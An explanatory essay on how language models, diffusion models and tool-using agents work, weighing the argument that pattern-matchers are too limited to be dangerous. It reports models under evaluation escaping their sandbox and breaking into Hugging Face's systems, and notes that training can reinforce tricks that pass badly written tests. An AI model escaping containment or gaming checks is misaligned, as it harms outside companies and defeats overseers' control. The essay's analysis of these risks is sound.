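# Are the Dangers of Text and Image Generators Premature? The Pattern-Matcher Argument and the Evidence from Tool Use

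## How text and image generators work, and how one is given tools

Text generators such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney are programs that find patterns in very large collections of human work and use them to produce new text or pictures. Some researchers argue that these programs only recombine patterns, so alarm about serious danger from them is premature. Others answer that a text generator connected to tools can run code and change things on real computers, regardless of what it understands. Both groups base their arguments on how the programs work, and text generators work largely by repeating one operation many times.

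### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program, in practice a large neural network, that takes a text and returns a probability for each *token* that could come next. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The network first gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words, where "all" scores 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

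To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If it draws "all", the network's next input is "So long and thanks for all", and the probability of "the" is 0.77. The program repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end. Before the softmax, it divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, which controls how random the draws are. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, and at 100 all four words have a probability of about 0.25. Because the draws are random, the same model can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next.

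Nobody sets the probabilities by hand. In the first and largest stage of training, *pretraining*, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and at each position compare its prediction with the token that really comes next. The measure of error, the *loss*, is the average over all *T* positions of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token:

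loss = (1/*T*) × Σ −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 if the right word is "all", which was given a probability of 0.44, and 2.53 if it is "that", at 0.08. The following "the", at 0.77, has a loss of 0.26, so the average loss for "all the" is 0.54. A correct prediction made with certainty has a loss of zero. After each batch of text, training shifts all the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. During training the network always predicts from the true preceding text, but in use it continues from its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

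Truth, grammar and arithmetic help a network predict text, although none of them appears in that formula. A network lowers its loss if it puts a high probability on "2" after "The square root of 4 is", and on "Virginia Woolf" after a phrase about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, it also lowers its loss if it learns from many sentences about professors to expect "he". Two networks that predict the training text equally well have the same loss, even if one has learned something like a method for square roots and the other has stored a great many phrases about them.

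### What later training adds

A freshly pretrained model continues text, so when given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it again, with the same loss, on instructions paired with suitable responses. This is called *instruction tuning*, and the model is still learning to imitate text. Next, people compare two candidate responses and mark the better one, and a training method such as reinforcement learning makes the preferred response more probable and the other less so.

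Reinforcement learning can also work without a human judge when a program can check the result. The program may compare the answer to a mathematical problem with a known one, or run a set of tests on a piece of software. The model generates several attempts at the same problem, the program scores each attempt 1 or 0, and the update raises the probability of the tokens in the attempts that scored above average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so one common version of the method gives each passing attempt a weight of +0.75 and each failing attempt a weight of −0.25.

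This kind of training differs from imitation because nobody has to supply a worked solution. The model produces its own text, and text that leads to a result that passes the check becomes more probable. This can include a trick that gets past a badly written test. A pretrained model can fairly be described as producing the likeliest continuation of text on the web, but that description no longer fits after much training of this kind. Models are also trained to use tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, states that Claude was trained on thousands of successful runs with the exact formats of certain tools, and that it calls these more reliably than equivalent tools that programmers design themselves.

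### Image generators

Most image generators work by *diffusion*. To train one, developers take a picture with its caption, mix a known amount of random noise into the picture and have a network estimate the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the noise added. They repeat this with a huge number of captioned pictures, at noise levels from faint grain to pure static. To make a new picture, the program starts with static and a description, subtracts part of the noise that the network estimates, and runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result, often for some tens of steps, until it has a picture that fits the description. The static contains no original picture, so the result depends on how pictures with similar captions looked in training. Some image generators instead predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts tokens. Both kinds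 only produce pictures, so the arguments about running code concern language models, which can use an image generator as one of their tools.

### Two senses of "pattern matching"

People on both sides agree that these systems match patterns, but they often mean different things by it. In a weak sense, a system matches patterns if its output depends on regularities it learned from data. This is true of every language model and diffusion model because of how developers train them, so we can't infer from it what a system is able to do. Even a network that had learned from data to add numbers of any length correctly would match patterns in this sense.

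The strong sense adds that the system has learned neither a general procedure, such as carrying digits, that would give right answers in cases unlike those it saw, nor a model of the situation the words describe. This claim does imply a limit. An argument from pattern matching to harmlessness needs the strong sense, so evidence for the weak sense does not support it.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching precisely enough to test. The paper's tasks use arbitrary symbols, but arithmetic can illustrate the idea. A learner that doesn't know what the signs mean might see that (2 + 3) × 2 and (1 + 4) × 2 both go with 10. If "2 + 3" and "1 + 4" lead to the same result in every context they share in the data, and they share enough contexts, the learner can treat them as interchangeable. Once it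 has seen (2 + 3) × 7 = 35, it can answer (1 + 4) × 7 by swapping one for the other, without doing any addition. The paper calls everything a learner can reach from its examples through chains of such swaps the *coverage* of the data, and defines pattern matching as generalisation within the coverage. If no chain of swaps leads to (6 + 8) × 7, a learner that reliably gets it right must be using some other mechanism.

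This definition is useful because the boundary depends only on the data, so one can calculate it before testing any model. Chang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on random tables that left little to learn except swaps, and the models' accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance. This result locates the limit of pattern matching, but it doesn't establish whether a large commercial model does more than match patterns. One also can't apply the calculation directly to such a model, because the calculation requires inputs of fixed length and a known set of examples. Commercial models take open-ended requests, and they are trained on so much of the web that the full set of examples isn't known.

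### One loop with a tool, step by step

A language model cannot open a file by itself. To give it tools, a developer surrounds it with other software, called the *harness*, and describes the tools in the *prompt*, the text that the model continues. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In Codex, a tool's description is a few lines of text that give its name (such as "shell"), a sentence on what it does and a list of the inputs it takes.

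Suppose a user wants the total of the "Amount" column in a spreadsheet of 400 expenses, and the harness provides a single tool, which runs Python programs.

1. The harness assembles the prompt from some general instructions, the description of the tool, the name of the file and the user's request. The 400 rows are not in it.

2. The model generates tokens. They form a request in the format that the harness expects, with the name of the tool and, as its input, a short program:

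```
import csv
rows = csv.DictReader(open("expenses.csv"))
print(sum(float(r["Amount"]) for r in rows))
```

3. The harness recognises the format, takes the program out of the request and runs it. The model is idle in the meantime.

4. The program fails. One cell contains "1,250.00", and Python's conversion function does not accept a comma in a number. What comes back is a line of text: `could not convert string to float: '1,250.00'`.

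5. The harness adds the request and the error message to the prompt and runs the model on the longer text. After a failed program and an error of this sort, a corrected program is a likely continuation, and the model generates one that strips the commas before adding up.

6. The harness runs the new program, which prints 48310.75, and adds that line to the prompt too.

7. The model generates an ordinary sentence that gives the total as 48,310.75. The sentence contains no request for a tool, so the harness shows it to the user and the loop ends.

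The model produced only text throughout. Anthropic's guide states that "the model never runs anything on its own." *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, likewise assigns every step that interacts with the outside world to a tool. Steps 2 and 5 are only the next-token prediction described above. The text becomes an action at step 3, when ordinary software carries out the request. If the program's three lines had deleted the spreadsheet, the harness would have run them too, unless someone had built in a rule against it. The model's part would have differed only in which tokens it produced. Agents that operate a desktop work the same way. The model produces a request for a click, and the harness performs the click and returns a screenshot as the next input.

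The model also retains nothing between calls. Codex, as Bolin describes it, sends the whole history again each time, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. The agent appears to remember its work because the model receives this text at every step. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, but a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its context window. When the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there.

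Models routinely make corrections like the one in step 5, but nothing guarantees that they will. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, if an error message shows that a request lacked a required input, Claude will retry two or three times and then apologise to the user. *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility* (Meijer, 2025) describes less orderly behaviour in models of early 2025. Asked to add the numbers from 10 down to 0 with a calculator available, a model often gave the sum without using it, and sometimes sent the calculator an expression with three dots in the middle. In another case, the calculator wrongly returned 0 for 1 + 2, and the model answered 3 anyway. The model was right, but the case shows that a tool's result is only more text in the prompt, which the model may not follow. These examples are old by the standards of the field, but the mechanism that allows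 them is the same today.

### Model, harness and agent

Everyday talk about "AI" does not separate the model, the harness and the agent involved in this loop. The *model* is the trained network that turns a text into probabilities for the next token. The *harness* is the software around it, which builds the prompt, offers the tools, carries out the requests and determines when to stop. The *agent* is the two running together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settles on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. The goal can simply be the user's request in the prompt, and neither definition requires wishes or understanding.

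The distinction matters for claims about limits, because an agent can do things that its model cannot. *LLMs as Parts of Systems* (Brooker, 2025) gives a deliberately trivial example. Some language models cannot reliably count the letter "r" in a word, but they can write a two-line program that counts it perfectly, and a system that also runs the program gets the right answer. A stronger model could count the letters itself, but Brooker estimates that this would cost about a million times more per word. A model's failure at a task on its own is therefore good evidence about the model but only weak evidence about the agent.

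The harness can also restrict what a model does. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of restraint that a product description may simply call "security". A *sandbox* sets the boundary within which programs can run, such as one folder with no internet connection. A *permission* rule determines which actions inside that boundary need a person's approval. In the spreadsheet example, even a perfect sandbox around the folder would allow a program to erase the expenses, and a rule requiring approval for every deletion would not stop a program that had already escaped the sandbox. Restraints may also cover only some of the tools. The sandbox in Codex applies to Codex's own shell tool, and tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

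Gertler and colleagues gather some figures on how much the harness contributes to performance. In one controlled comparison on 169 programming tasks, a single package of changes to the harness raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the model held fixed. In another comparison, on 50 tasks, a model solved one task (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. This sixfold difference deserves little weight, because the numbers are so small and the comparison did not equalise the computing power that each harness used. The controlled comparison is harder to dismiss. A score that the press reports under a model's name is a score for that model in a particular harness, and Gertler and colleagues want developers to publish the details of both.

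## The argument that pattern-matchers are too limited to be dangerous

The case for calling alarm about generators premature rests on four claims, though people who make it rarely spell them all out:

1. Text and image generators reproduce statistical patterns from their training data.
2. They therefore lack understanding, goals and the ability to plan.
3. Serious danger requires understanding, goals and planning.
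4. Alarm about these systems is therefore premature.

The best defences of the separate claims come from different people, and some of those people reject the conclusion.

### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known argument that text generators understand nothing is a thought experiment by two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The paper defines the form of language as what one can observe of it, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. It defines meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker wants to convey. This relation is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the speaker's intent, and understanding *e* means recovering *i* from it. A program trained only to predict text gets many examples of *e* but none of *i*, so Bender and Koller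 conclude that it can't learn the relation, however much text it gets.

In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well, because those replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in response to similar messages, and A may well accept that. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus cannot give a useful answer. GPT-2, an OpenAI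 model from 2019, responded "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but so do many web pages, so this alone is little evidence against the argument. Bender and Koller expected pattern-matchers to fail on new requests, because people keep having new things to say about a changing world, and an octopus that didn't understand meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply.

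Another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments is closer to tool use. A model is trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without their inputs or outputs, and then asked to work out what a program will print. They call the test ridiculous because nothing in the training data shows what running a program does. But they concede that some of that code consists of unit tests, which pair an input with the right output, and that a learner equipped to use them could conceivably pick up what Java means. Developers now do something close to this when they run a model's programs against tests and reinforce the ones that pass. On its own terms, the octopus argument therefore fits a freshly pretrained model better than the products that companies build from one.

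Others dispute this definition of meaning. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, says in *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023) that tying meaning to things in the world is too narrow, and that the contexts in which a word appears already give its meaning. On that view, a text generator has access to a good deal of meaning.

The argument's slogan, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means drawn at random from a probability distribution. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The part about probabilities is pattern matching in the weak sense, and nobody disputes it. The part about meaning is a much stronger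 claim, and the paper adds that the text has no basis in any model of the world either. The paper argues that these systems do real harm, partly because readers take the output for meaningful speech, and does not conclude that alarm is premature.

Two essays on the blog TechTalks drew that inference. *A dog, a horse, and a GPT large language model* (April 2023) compares language models to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do sums by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans tapped until people nearby involuntarily signaled him to stop, and that he failed whenever none of them knew the answer. The essay argues that the simplest explanation for a chatbot's apparent reasoning is that it is paraphrasing its training text. *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (June 2023) argues that although a computer that reasons will describe a solution,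 describing a solution doesn't prove that a computer has reasoned.

That is correct, and a good warning against inferring a mind from fluent text, but it doesn't support the opposite conclusion, that the computer *hasn't* reasoned. The June essay reaches that conclusion by stating that a model's "sole function is to predict the next word". This describes what training rewards and leaves open what the network has learned in order to make those predictions. The April essay's author was more careful in reply to readers, claiming only that cognitive abilities weren't needed to explain the evidence so far.

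Even if all of this is true, it concerns only understanding, and the argument also depends on pattern-matchers having no goals and not planning. A system might not understand what a speaker means and still put the steps of a job in a workable order.

### LeCun's cat

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta before founding AMI Labs, makes the case about planning. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that the debate on existential risk was "very premature" and would remain so until somebody had designed a machine that could learn as well as a cat (Business Insider, *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans*, 2023). That February he had written that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before it reached human level (post reproduced in Language Log, *LLM vs. a cat?*, 2024).

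His main reason is that language models "do not understand how the world works". Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese report, gives his later estimate of how much they miss. A typical large model learns from about 20 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes at 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with perhaps 2 megabytes a second travelling from the eyes to the brain. That comes to about 115 terabytes (the report gives nearly 100) of data about a physical world that text describes only in part.

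He also says that machines learn inefficiently. He told the *Financial Times*, in remarks that CoinGeek quotes, that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice and that no self-driving car can do that. This is somewhat at odds with his other comparison, in which the child takes in nearly twice as much data as the model. The learner driver has also had 17 years of seeing the world before those 20 hours. LeCun's figures are better evidence that text is the wrong kind of experience than that models need too much of it.

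In 2023, LeCun said the models were "not capable of planning" or of real reasoning. Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* reports that a year later he told the *Wall Street Journal* that they also lacked persistent memory, which cats have. Of all his reasons, the inability to plan bears most directly on danger and is the easiest to test.

The cat condition is about how a design learns, so a model wouldn't meet it even by passing every law exam. Most test results therefore can't show that a model meets the condition, but the condition is also less closely related to danger. A cat meets it without threatening humanity, while a computer worm that learns nothing can shut down a hospital. The absence of a cat-level learner rules out extinction risk only if something like human-level intelligence is needed to threaten extinction, and cat-level learning is needed to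 reach that intelligence. LeCun believes at least the second of these assumptions, but neither rules out smaller disasters.

### Why danger might need a goal

The claim that serious danger requires goals is intuitively appealing because most frightening stories about AI involve machines that want something. LeCun responds that intelligence and the wish to dominate are different things, and points out that Albert Einstein was neither rich nor powerful. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) traces the impulse to dominate to a survival instinct that animals evolved and AI never had occasion to develop. LeCun also told the *Financial Times* that developers could build "moral character" into a machine as intelligent as a person. He therefore has a separate reason for calm, which would still apply if a system could learn as well as a cat.

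Walid Saba, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, wrote *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?* after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. In the post, he tries to prove that a language model could not pursue a harmful goal even if it had one. A system that sets out to cause harm needs a plan made up of subgoals *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on. Before it moves on to *g*₂, it must know that *g*₁ is done, which means knowing that something is now true that wasn't before. Saba argues that language models can't tell what is true, so the system would never get past the first step.

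The weak point is the last premise. In the spreadsheet example, the text coming back from the harness was enough to make the model's output depend on whether a step had succeeded. After the error message it generated a different program, and after the total it stopped. This works whether or not we call it knowing, just as a thermostat turns the heating off at the right temperature without knowing anything. Saba describes language models as passive, which is fair for a model on its own, but an agent gets reports from outside. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an agent completing a plan. The agent may still misuse the reports, as Meijer's models did with the calculator, and small errors may add up over a long task, so one has to measure how far a given agent gets.

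The economics blogger Noah Smith focused less on models' internal limits than on what they can do. In Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he wrote that language models only talk, and only when somebody tells them to. He considered ways humanity might die out, including nuclear war, engineered disease and killer robots, and found no plausible way for a chatbot to cause any of them. He added that chatbots couldn't get into a banking system or change their internet address "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do." Companies have since built and trained them to use computers. That doesn't give chatbots a way to cause human extinction, but Smith's general reassurance that they only talk no longer holds.

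### LeCun after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Indian Express (*Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*). Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, described the breach as a wake-up call about agents that cheat and deceive in pursuit of goals nobody intended.

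LeCun has not changed his mind about language models. On 9 July, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported his view that they are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence. In September he told an audience in Paris that they were very limited and "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's French-language report, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). AMI Labs is pursuing *world models* instead. LeCun's version, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is meant to build an internal representation of its surroundings and predict how they will change, whereas a language model predicts the next piece of text.

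Yann LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's incidents gave him "zero concerns" and were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". On 12 October he said in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, a Korean news report).

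LeCun's conclusion is the same as in 2023, but part of his reasoning is new. His argument that the models can't plan would hold in any sandbox. He now also points to leaks in the sandboxes, a failure by the people who ran them. That is reassuring only to the extent that one trusts those people to do better, and LeCun himself says that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. The exception he made in Seoul also matters a great deal here, because agents act on computers through software. None of this contradicts his view that extinction is science fiction, but his position no longer rests on the limits of pattern matching alone.

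### Which harms need goals and planning

People who say "dangerous" may have very different harms in mind, and these make different demands on the model.

| Harm | How it comes about | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, abusive or false text and pictures | People believe them or pass them on | Fluency, or a convincing picture |
| Fraud, propaganda, help with a weapon | A person has the goal and asks for help | Enough skill to be of use |
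| An agent deletes files or attacks an outside company | The harness carries out its requests and the restraints fail | Enough skill to get through several steps |
| A system works for months to take power from people | It sticks to an aim nobody gave it, through setbacks and resistance | Goals and planning, or something that does the same work |

Only the danger in the last row clearly requires goals and planning. LeCun, Saba and Smith were mostly writing about that row, and their argument has some force there, but it doesn't carry over to the others. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* made this complaint about the 2023 interview, pointing to biased image generators and a wave of disinformation, neither of which depends on a machine that plans. The April essay on TechTalks accepts that models, like any tools, may cause harm when people misuse them. Saba goes further and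 excludes misuse by definition, since for him a "dangerous" thing must be able to decide on a goal, not merely cause damage. That definition makes the claim about goals true, but readers can't infer from the conclusion whether to expect damage.

The Hugging Face break-in belongs in the third row, and the best evidence for putting it there comes from people who deny that software has purposes. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected to Bengio's description, arguing that an artefact has only the purposes its developers built in through its specification, incentives and testing. She sees such behaviour as evidence about the developer's tests and safeguards, not about a will emerging in the software. If she is right, a system without goals of its own broke into a company, so an intrusion of that kind doesn't require them. Dignum doesn't conclude that concern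 is premature. She wants mandatory testing before release and liability for foreseeable harm.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also doubts that language systems understand text, but he does not conclude that they are too limited to be dangerous. Bender and Koller (2020) quoted him with approval as saying that such systems were a long way from truly understanding prose. Axios later reported tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. In September 2026, Marcus responded in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) by attacking the American government for doing nothing.

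The argument uses "understanding" in two senses. The octopus argument supports the claim that models lack understanding in a demanding sense, the ability to recover what a speaker intends. The claim that danger requires understanding is plausible only in a much less demanding sense, the ability to do the right next thing in a reasonable range of situations. A system can have this second ability without the first. The April essay on TechTalks defends the argument but includes an example of this. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, once thought that a computer would need general intelligence to play chess well, but much simpler mechanisms were enough. The essay uses the example to deflate claims about machine minds, but it is equally good evidence against the idea that a machine without a mind must be incapable.

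### If models match patterns only in the weak sense

If generators match patterns only in the weak sense, it does not follow that they are too limited to be dangerous, because a network that had learned from data how to plan would also match patterns in that sense. "It only predicts the next word" would accurately describe how the model produces its output, but would place no limit on what that output can achieve. Anyone who wants the conclusion has to argue that generators match patterns in the strong sense, which is a claim about particular systems that experiments can count against.

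Being a pattern matcher, even in the strong sense, makes a model less limited in the harm it can do than it seems to. A pure pattern matcher can still be right about unseen cases within the coverage of its data, as Chang and colleagues define coverage. It would be limited in how new its achievements could be, but much harm isn't new. A fraudulent email resembles earlier fraudulent emails, and an attack on a badly maintained server may follow published instructions step by step.

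Smith answered one version of this by arguing that if a chatbot can explain how to make a weapon, the method was already in some book or paper, and a determined person could have found it without help. That is a reasonable answer when the danger comes from information. It is weaker for an agent, which can also carry out the method, and can do so on a thousand servers at once.

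## The argument that generators do harm because they do not understand

The researchers who made the term "stochastic parrot" famous agree with LeCun that language models don't understand what they produce, but they have never taken this as a reason not to worry. They argue that fluent text misleads people because nobody means it or answers for it, and that the companies selling it already do harm. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote the octopus paper with Koller and then *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with three others, including Timnit Gebru, who ran Google's AI ethics team at the time, and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), a Spanish-language interview in El País, Gebru lost that job because of her work with Bender. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who worked under Gebru, resigned when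 Gebru lost her job and is now research director of DAIR, an institute that Gebru founded a year later. Bender and Hanna have since written a book, *The AI Con*.

### What readers add to the text

Bender explains why chatbots are so convincing by describing how people read. She told El País that people who know a language well stop noticing the words as forms and seem to experience the meaning directly. They actually reconstruct the meaning from what they know of the author's beliefs and a guess about why the author chose those words. They do this by reflex, even with a chatbot's text, and so imagine a mind where there are only numbers. The octopus can pass for B because A supplies the meaning of its messages in the same way.

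People then trust the mind they have imagined. A patient who gets odd advice from a doctor can ask what she based it on, and can complain about her if the answer is poor. A chatbot's answers have the same confident tone, but Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, describe them as "text that actually no one is accountable for". They blame the companies for encouraging users to imagine a mind through design choices such as the chat window and the use of "I". Bender adds another example in a November interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026): the row of dots that appears before a reply, as if somebody were typing.

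Her everyday example is a shop's closing time. Google's AI summary may give it as 6 p.m., but the summary is sometimes wrong, and she might prefer the shop's own website because the people who run the shop know when they close. She thinks links under the answer don't solve the problem, since a reader who doesn't click on them can't tell whether the answer matches the source. This is a fair point about readers' habits, but it counts equally against a careless newspaper. It also leaves out how often the summary is wrong. Whether people are worse off with the summary depends on that and on how many of them would otherwise have checked.

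Bender and Inie also want people to talk differently about these systems. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to prove. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Similarly, Bender and Inie would ask what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", because asking what it is good for means considering who uses it and why. They object to phrases such as "ChatGPT helps the students" because they leave out the people who built the system and put it in a classroom.

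Bender and Inie's most serious examples concern people who treat chatbots as therapists or lovers. They report that people who often have romantic exchanges with chatbots tend to be more depressed and less satisfied with their lives. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek out such exchanges, so this association doesn't show how much of their unhappiness the chatbots caused.

### Who pays now

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) begins with environmental harm. Larger models consume more resources, and the paper argues that marginalised communities are the least likely to benefit from the technology and the most likely to suffer from its environmental effects. The more training data a company collects from the web, the harder it is to know what the data contains, and web text overrepresents the views of people who are already dominant. A model trained on it can reproduce prejudices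 that nobody has documented. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors recommended weighing the costs before building a model, selecting and documenting the data, and looking for research directions other than ever larger models. In their book, Bender and Hanna also discuss labour, and say that the supposedly automatic systems wouldn't function without thousands of remote workers.

People who worry about human extinction often accept that these harms are real but rank them lower. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he saw AI as the existential risk and not climate change. She remembers him answering that climate change would not kill every human and that AI could. Hanna reports a similar answer from Geoffrey Hinton, who developed key algorithms behind generative AI and left Google to warn about where it was heading. She says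 he told critics like her that their concerns affect few people while his affect all of humanity. She observes that those few are mostly poor or Black.

Hanna makes a good point about fairness, but it doesn't settle the comparison. A catastrophe with even a modest probability would outweigh a great deal of biased text, and poor people would die in it too. A better reply for her side is that Musk and Hinton multiply an enormous harm by a probability nobody has measured, whereas present harms are countable. Gebru and Bender consider the danger a fantasy that helps companies sell their products.

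The two priorities may conflict less in practice than this quarrel suggests. Bender told El Español that talk of thinking machines distracts from the companies whose actions the law ought to govern. She wants rules on privacy, fraud, disinformation, cybercrime and the environmental effects of data centres. Someone who fears extinction could support all of these rules while also asking for others.

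Much of this case doesn't depend on whether models understand. A data centre would use as much electricity if its model understood every word, and many people understand the prejudices they write down. Lack of understanding matters most for misplaced trust, because that harm comes from readers' wrong assumptions about what produced the text.

### What "stochastic parrot" claims

Mitchell and Bender, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the phrase in 2026, after five years in which people had both adopted it as a slogan and attacked it. Mitchell's March essay was headlined "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". In May, Bender responded to common misreadings with a list of "frequently unasked questions". She says the phrase is a description, not an empirical hypothesis. She doesn't say that a model is "just" a parrot, and she notes that commercial products contain other components besides the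 language model.

Mitchell's headline may sound like a retraction. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who writes about AI and generally defends the 2021 paper, recommends her essay but warns in *On Flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, that it says more than the headline. Bender also has her own reason to avoid calling AI a parrot. In *Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that the term "AI" has never referred to one coherent technology, since people apply it to programs that fold proteins, play chess and match faces as well as to text generators (Bender, 2026). The sentence "AI is a stochastic parrot" therefore has no definite subject.

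In October, Salvaggio (2026) went through the original definition sentence by sentence. Under that definition, a language model's text is not based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. He accepts the claim about intention, because a language model has no message of its own to send. He finds the claim about the reader the hardest to accept, because developers train language models on people's judgements of their responses, and so fit the text to an imagined reader.

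In discussing models of the world, he considers a chatbot that looks up whether a train has left. He thinks the lookup makes the chatbot more useful but changes little about whether it understands what the words mean, because the timetable reaches the model only as more text. A passenger on the platform, like the user with the spreadsheet, needs the chatbot only to be useful.

### From a parrot to a flock

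Earlier, in February, Salvaggio (2026) tried to extend the metaphor to agents in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*. He describes an agentic system as a stack of parrots whose outputs interact, a "stochastic flock". He grants that such systems can write code to solve a problem and keep rewriting it until it works, but he worries that people who used to read thoughtful intent into text will now read it into code.

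He expects several kinds of harm even if the tools are useful. People will produce software faster than anyone can review it. Mistakes will accumulate unnoticed, and when one hurts somebody, it will be hard to establish who is responsible. Officials will be tempted to treat every social problem as a coding problem. Because an agent runs its model repeatedly, a beginner who changes one line of code will use far more computing power than the change justifies.

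His examples are invented but plausible. A household finance program works for the man who asked for it, but a hard-coded value causes overdraft fees when a single mother uses it. A small town's program for scheduling rubbish collection sends requests to a spreadsheet that it deletes every night. Both programs could have passed a quick test by their owners. An agent that stops when its code runs without an error cannot detect a mistake that produces no error, unless someone has thought to check for it.

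Salvaggio also responds to critics who share memes of chatbots' blunders. He argues that these systems wouldn't threaten jobs if they didn't work, or the environment if nobody used them. If they were useless, critics would only have to wait for the industry to collapse. This is almost the reverse of the pattern-matcher argument, since he thinks the harms grow as the systems get better.

Bender did not welcome Salvaggio's defence, and told him publicly that she hadn't got past his first sentence, "AI technology is advancing". When she read on, she asked which systems he meant, how he measured an advance, and what he thought models could do that she and her co-authors denied. He answered that models generate text, code or images that sometimes give people what they ask for, as Cybernetic Forests records. By then he had moved away from describing agents as "stochastic parrots", partly because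 he had noticed that people often stop listening once they hear the phrase. Bender links the hostility to this particular metaphor with misogyny, and Salvaggio agrees.

### What is left to test

If "stochastic parrot" only describes how a model produces text, it sets no limit on the model's abilities, just as pattern matching in the weak sense sets none. No achievement can then refute it, although people who borrow the slogan often use it to predict failures. The 2021 paper's denial that the text rests on any model of the world is easier to test, because a network might contain such a model and researchers can look for it.

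In any case, researchers can test the critics' claims about people. They can find out whether readers can tell when fluent text is false, whether readers trust it more than it deserves, and who loses money, work or reputation when a company releases a generator. These questions matter more to Bender's argument than any test of the model's abilities, and studies of persuasion bear directly on whether readers can tell when text is false.

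### Persuasion by volume

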